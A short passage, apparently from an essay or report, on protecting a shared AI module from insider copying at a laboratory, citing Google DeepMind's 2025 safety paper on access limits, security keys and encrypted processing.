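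Encryption protects the module only until the laboratory decrypts it. A dishonest employee can then copy it as easily as a list of swaps, and the developer can't recall either. The laboratory would need the kind of protection that AI companies use for their own weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends giving people access only while they need it, verifying their identity with security keys, and using encrypted processing. A developer that doesn't trust the laboratory to do this can keep the module on its own servers, but the laboratory then has to send its questions to the developer.
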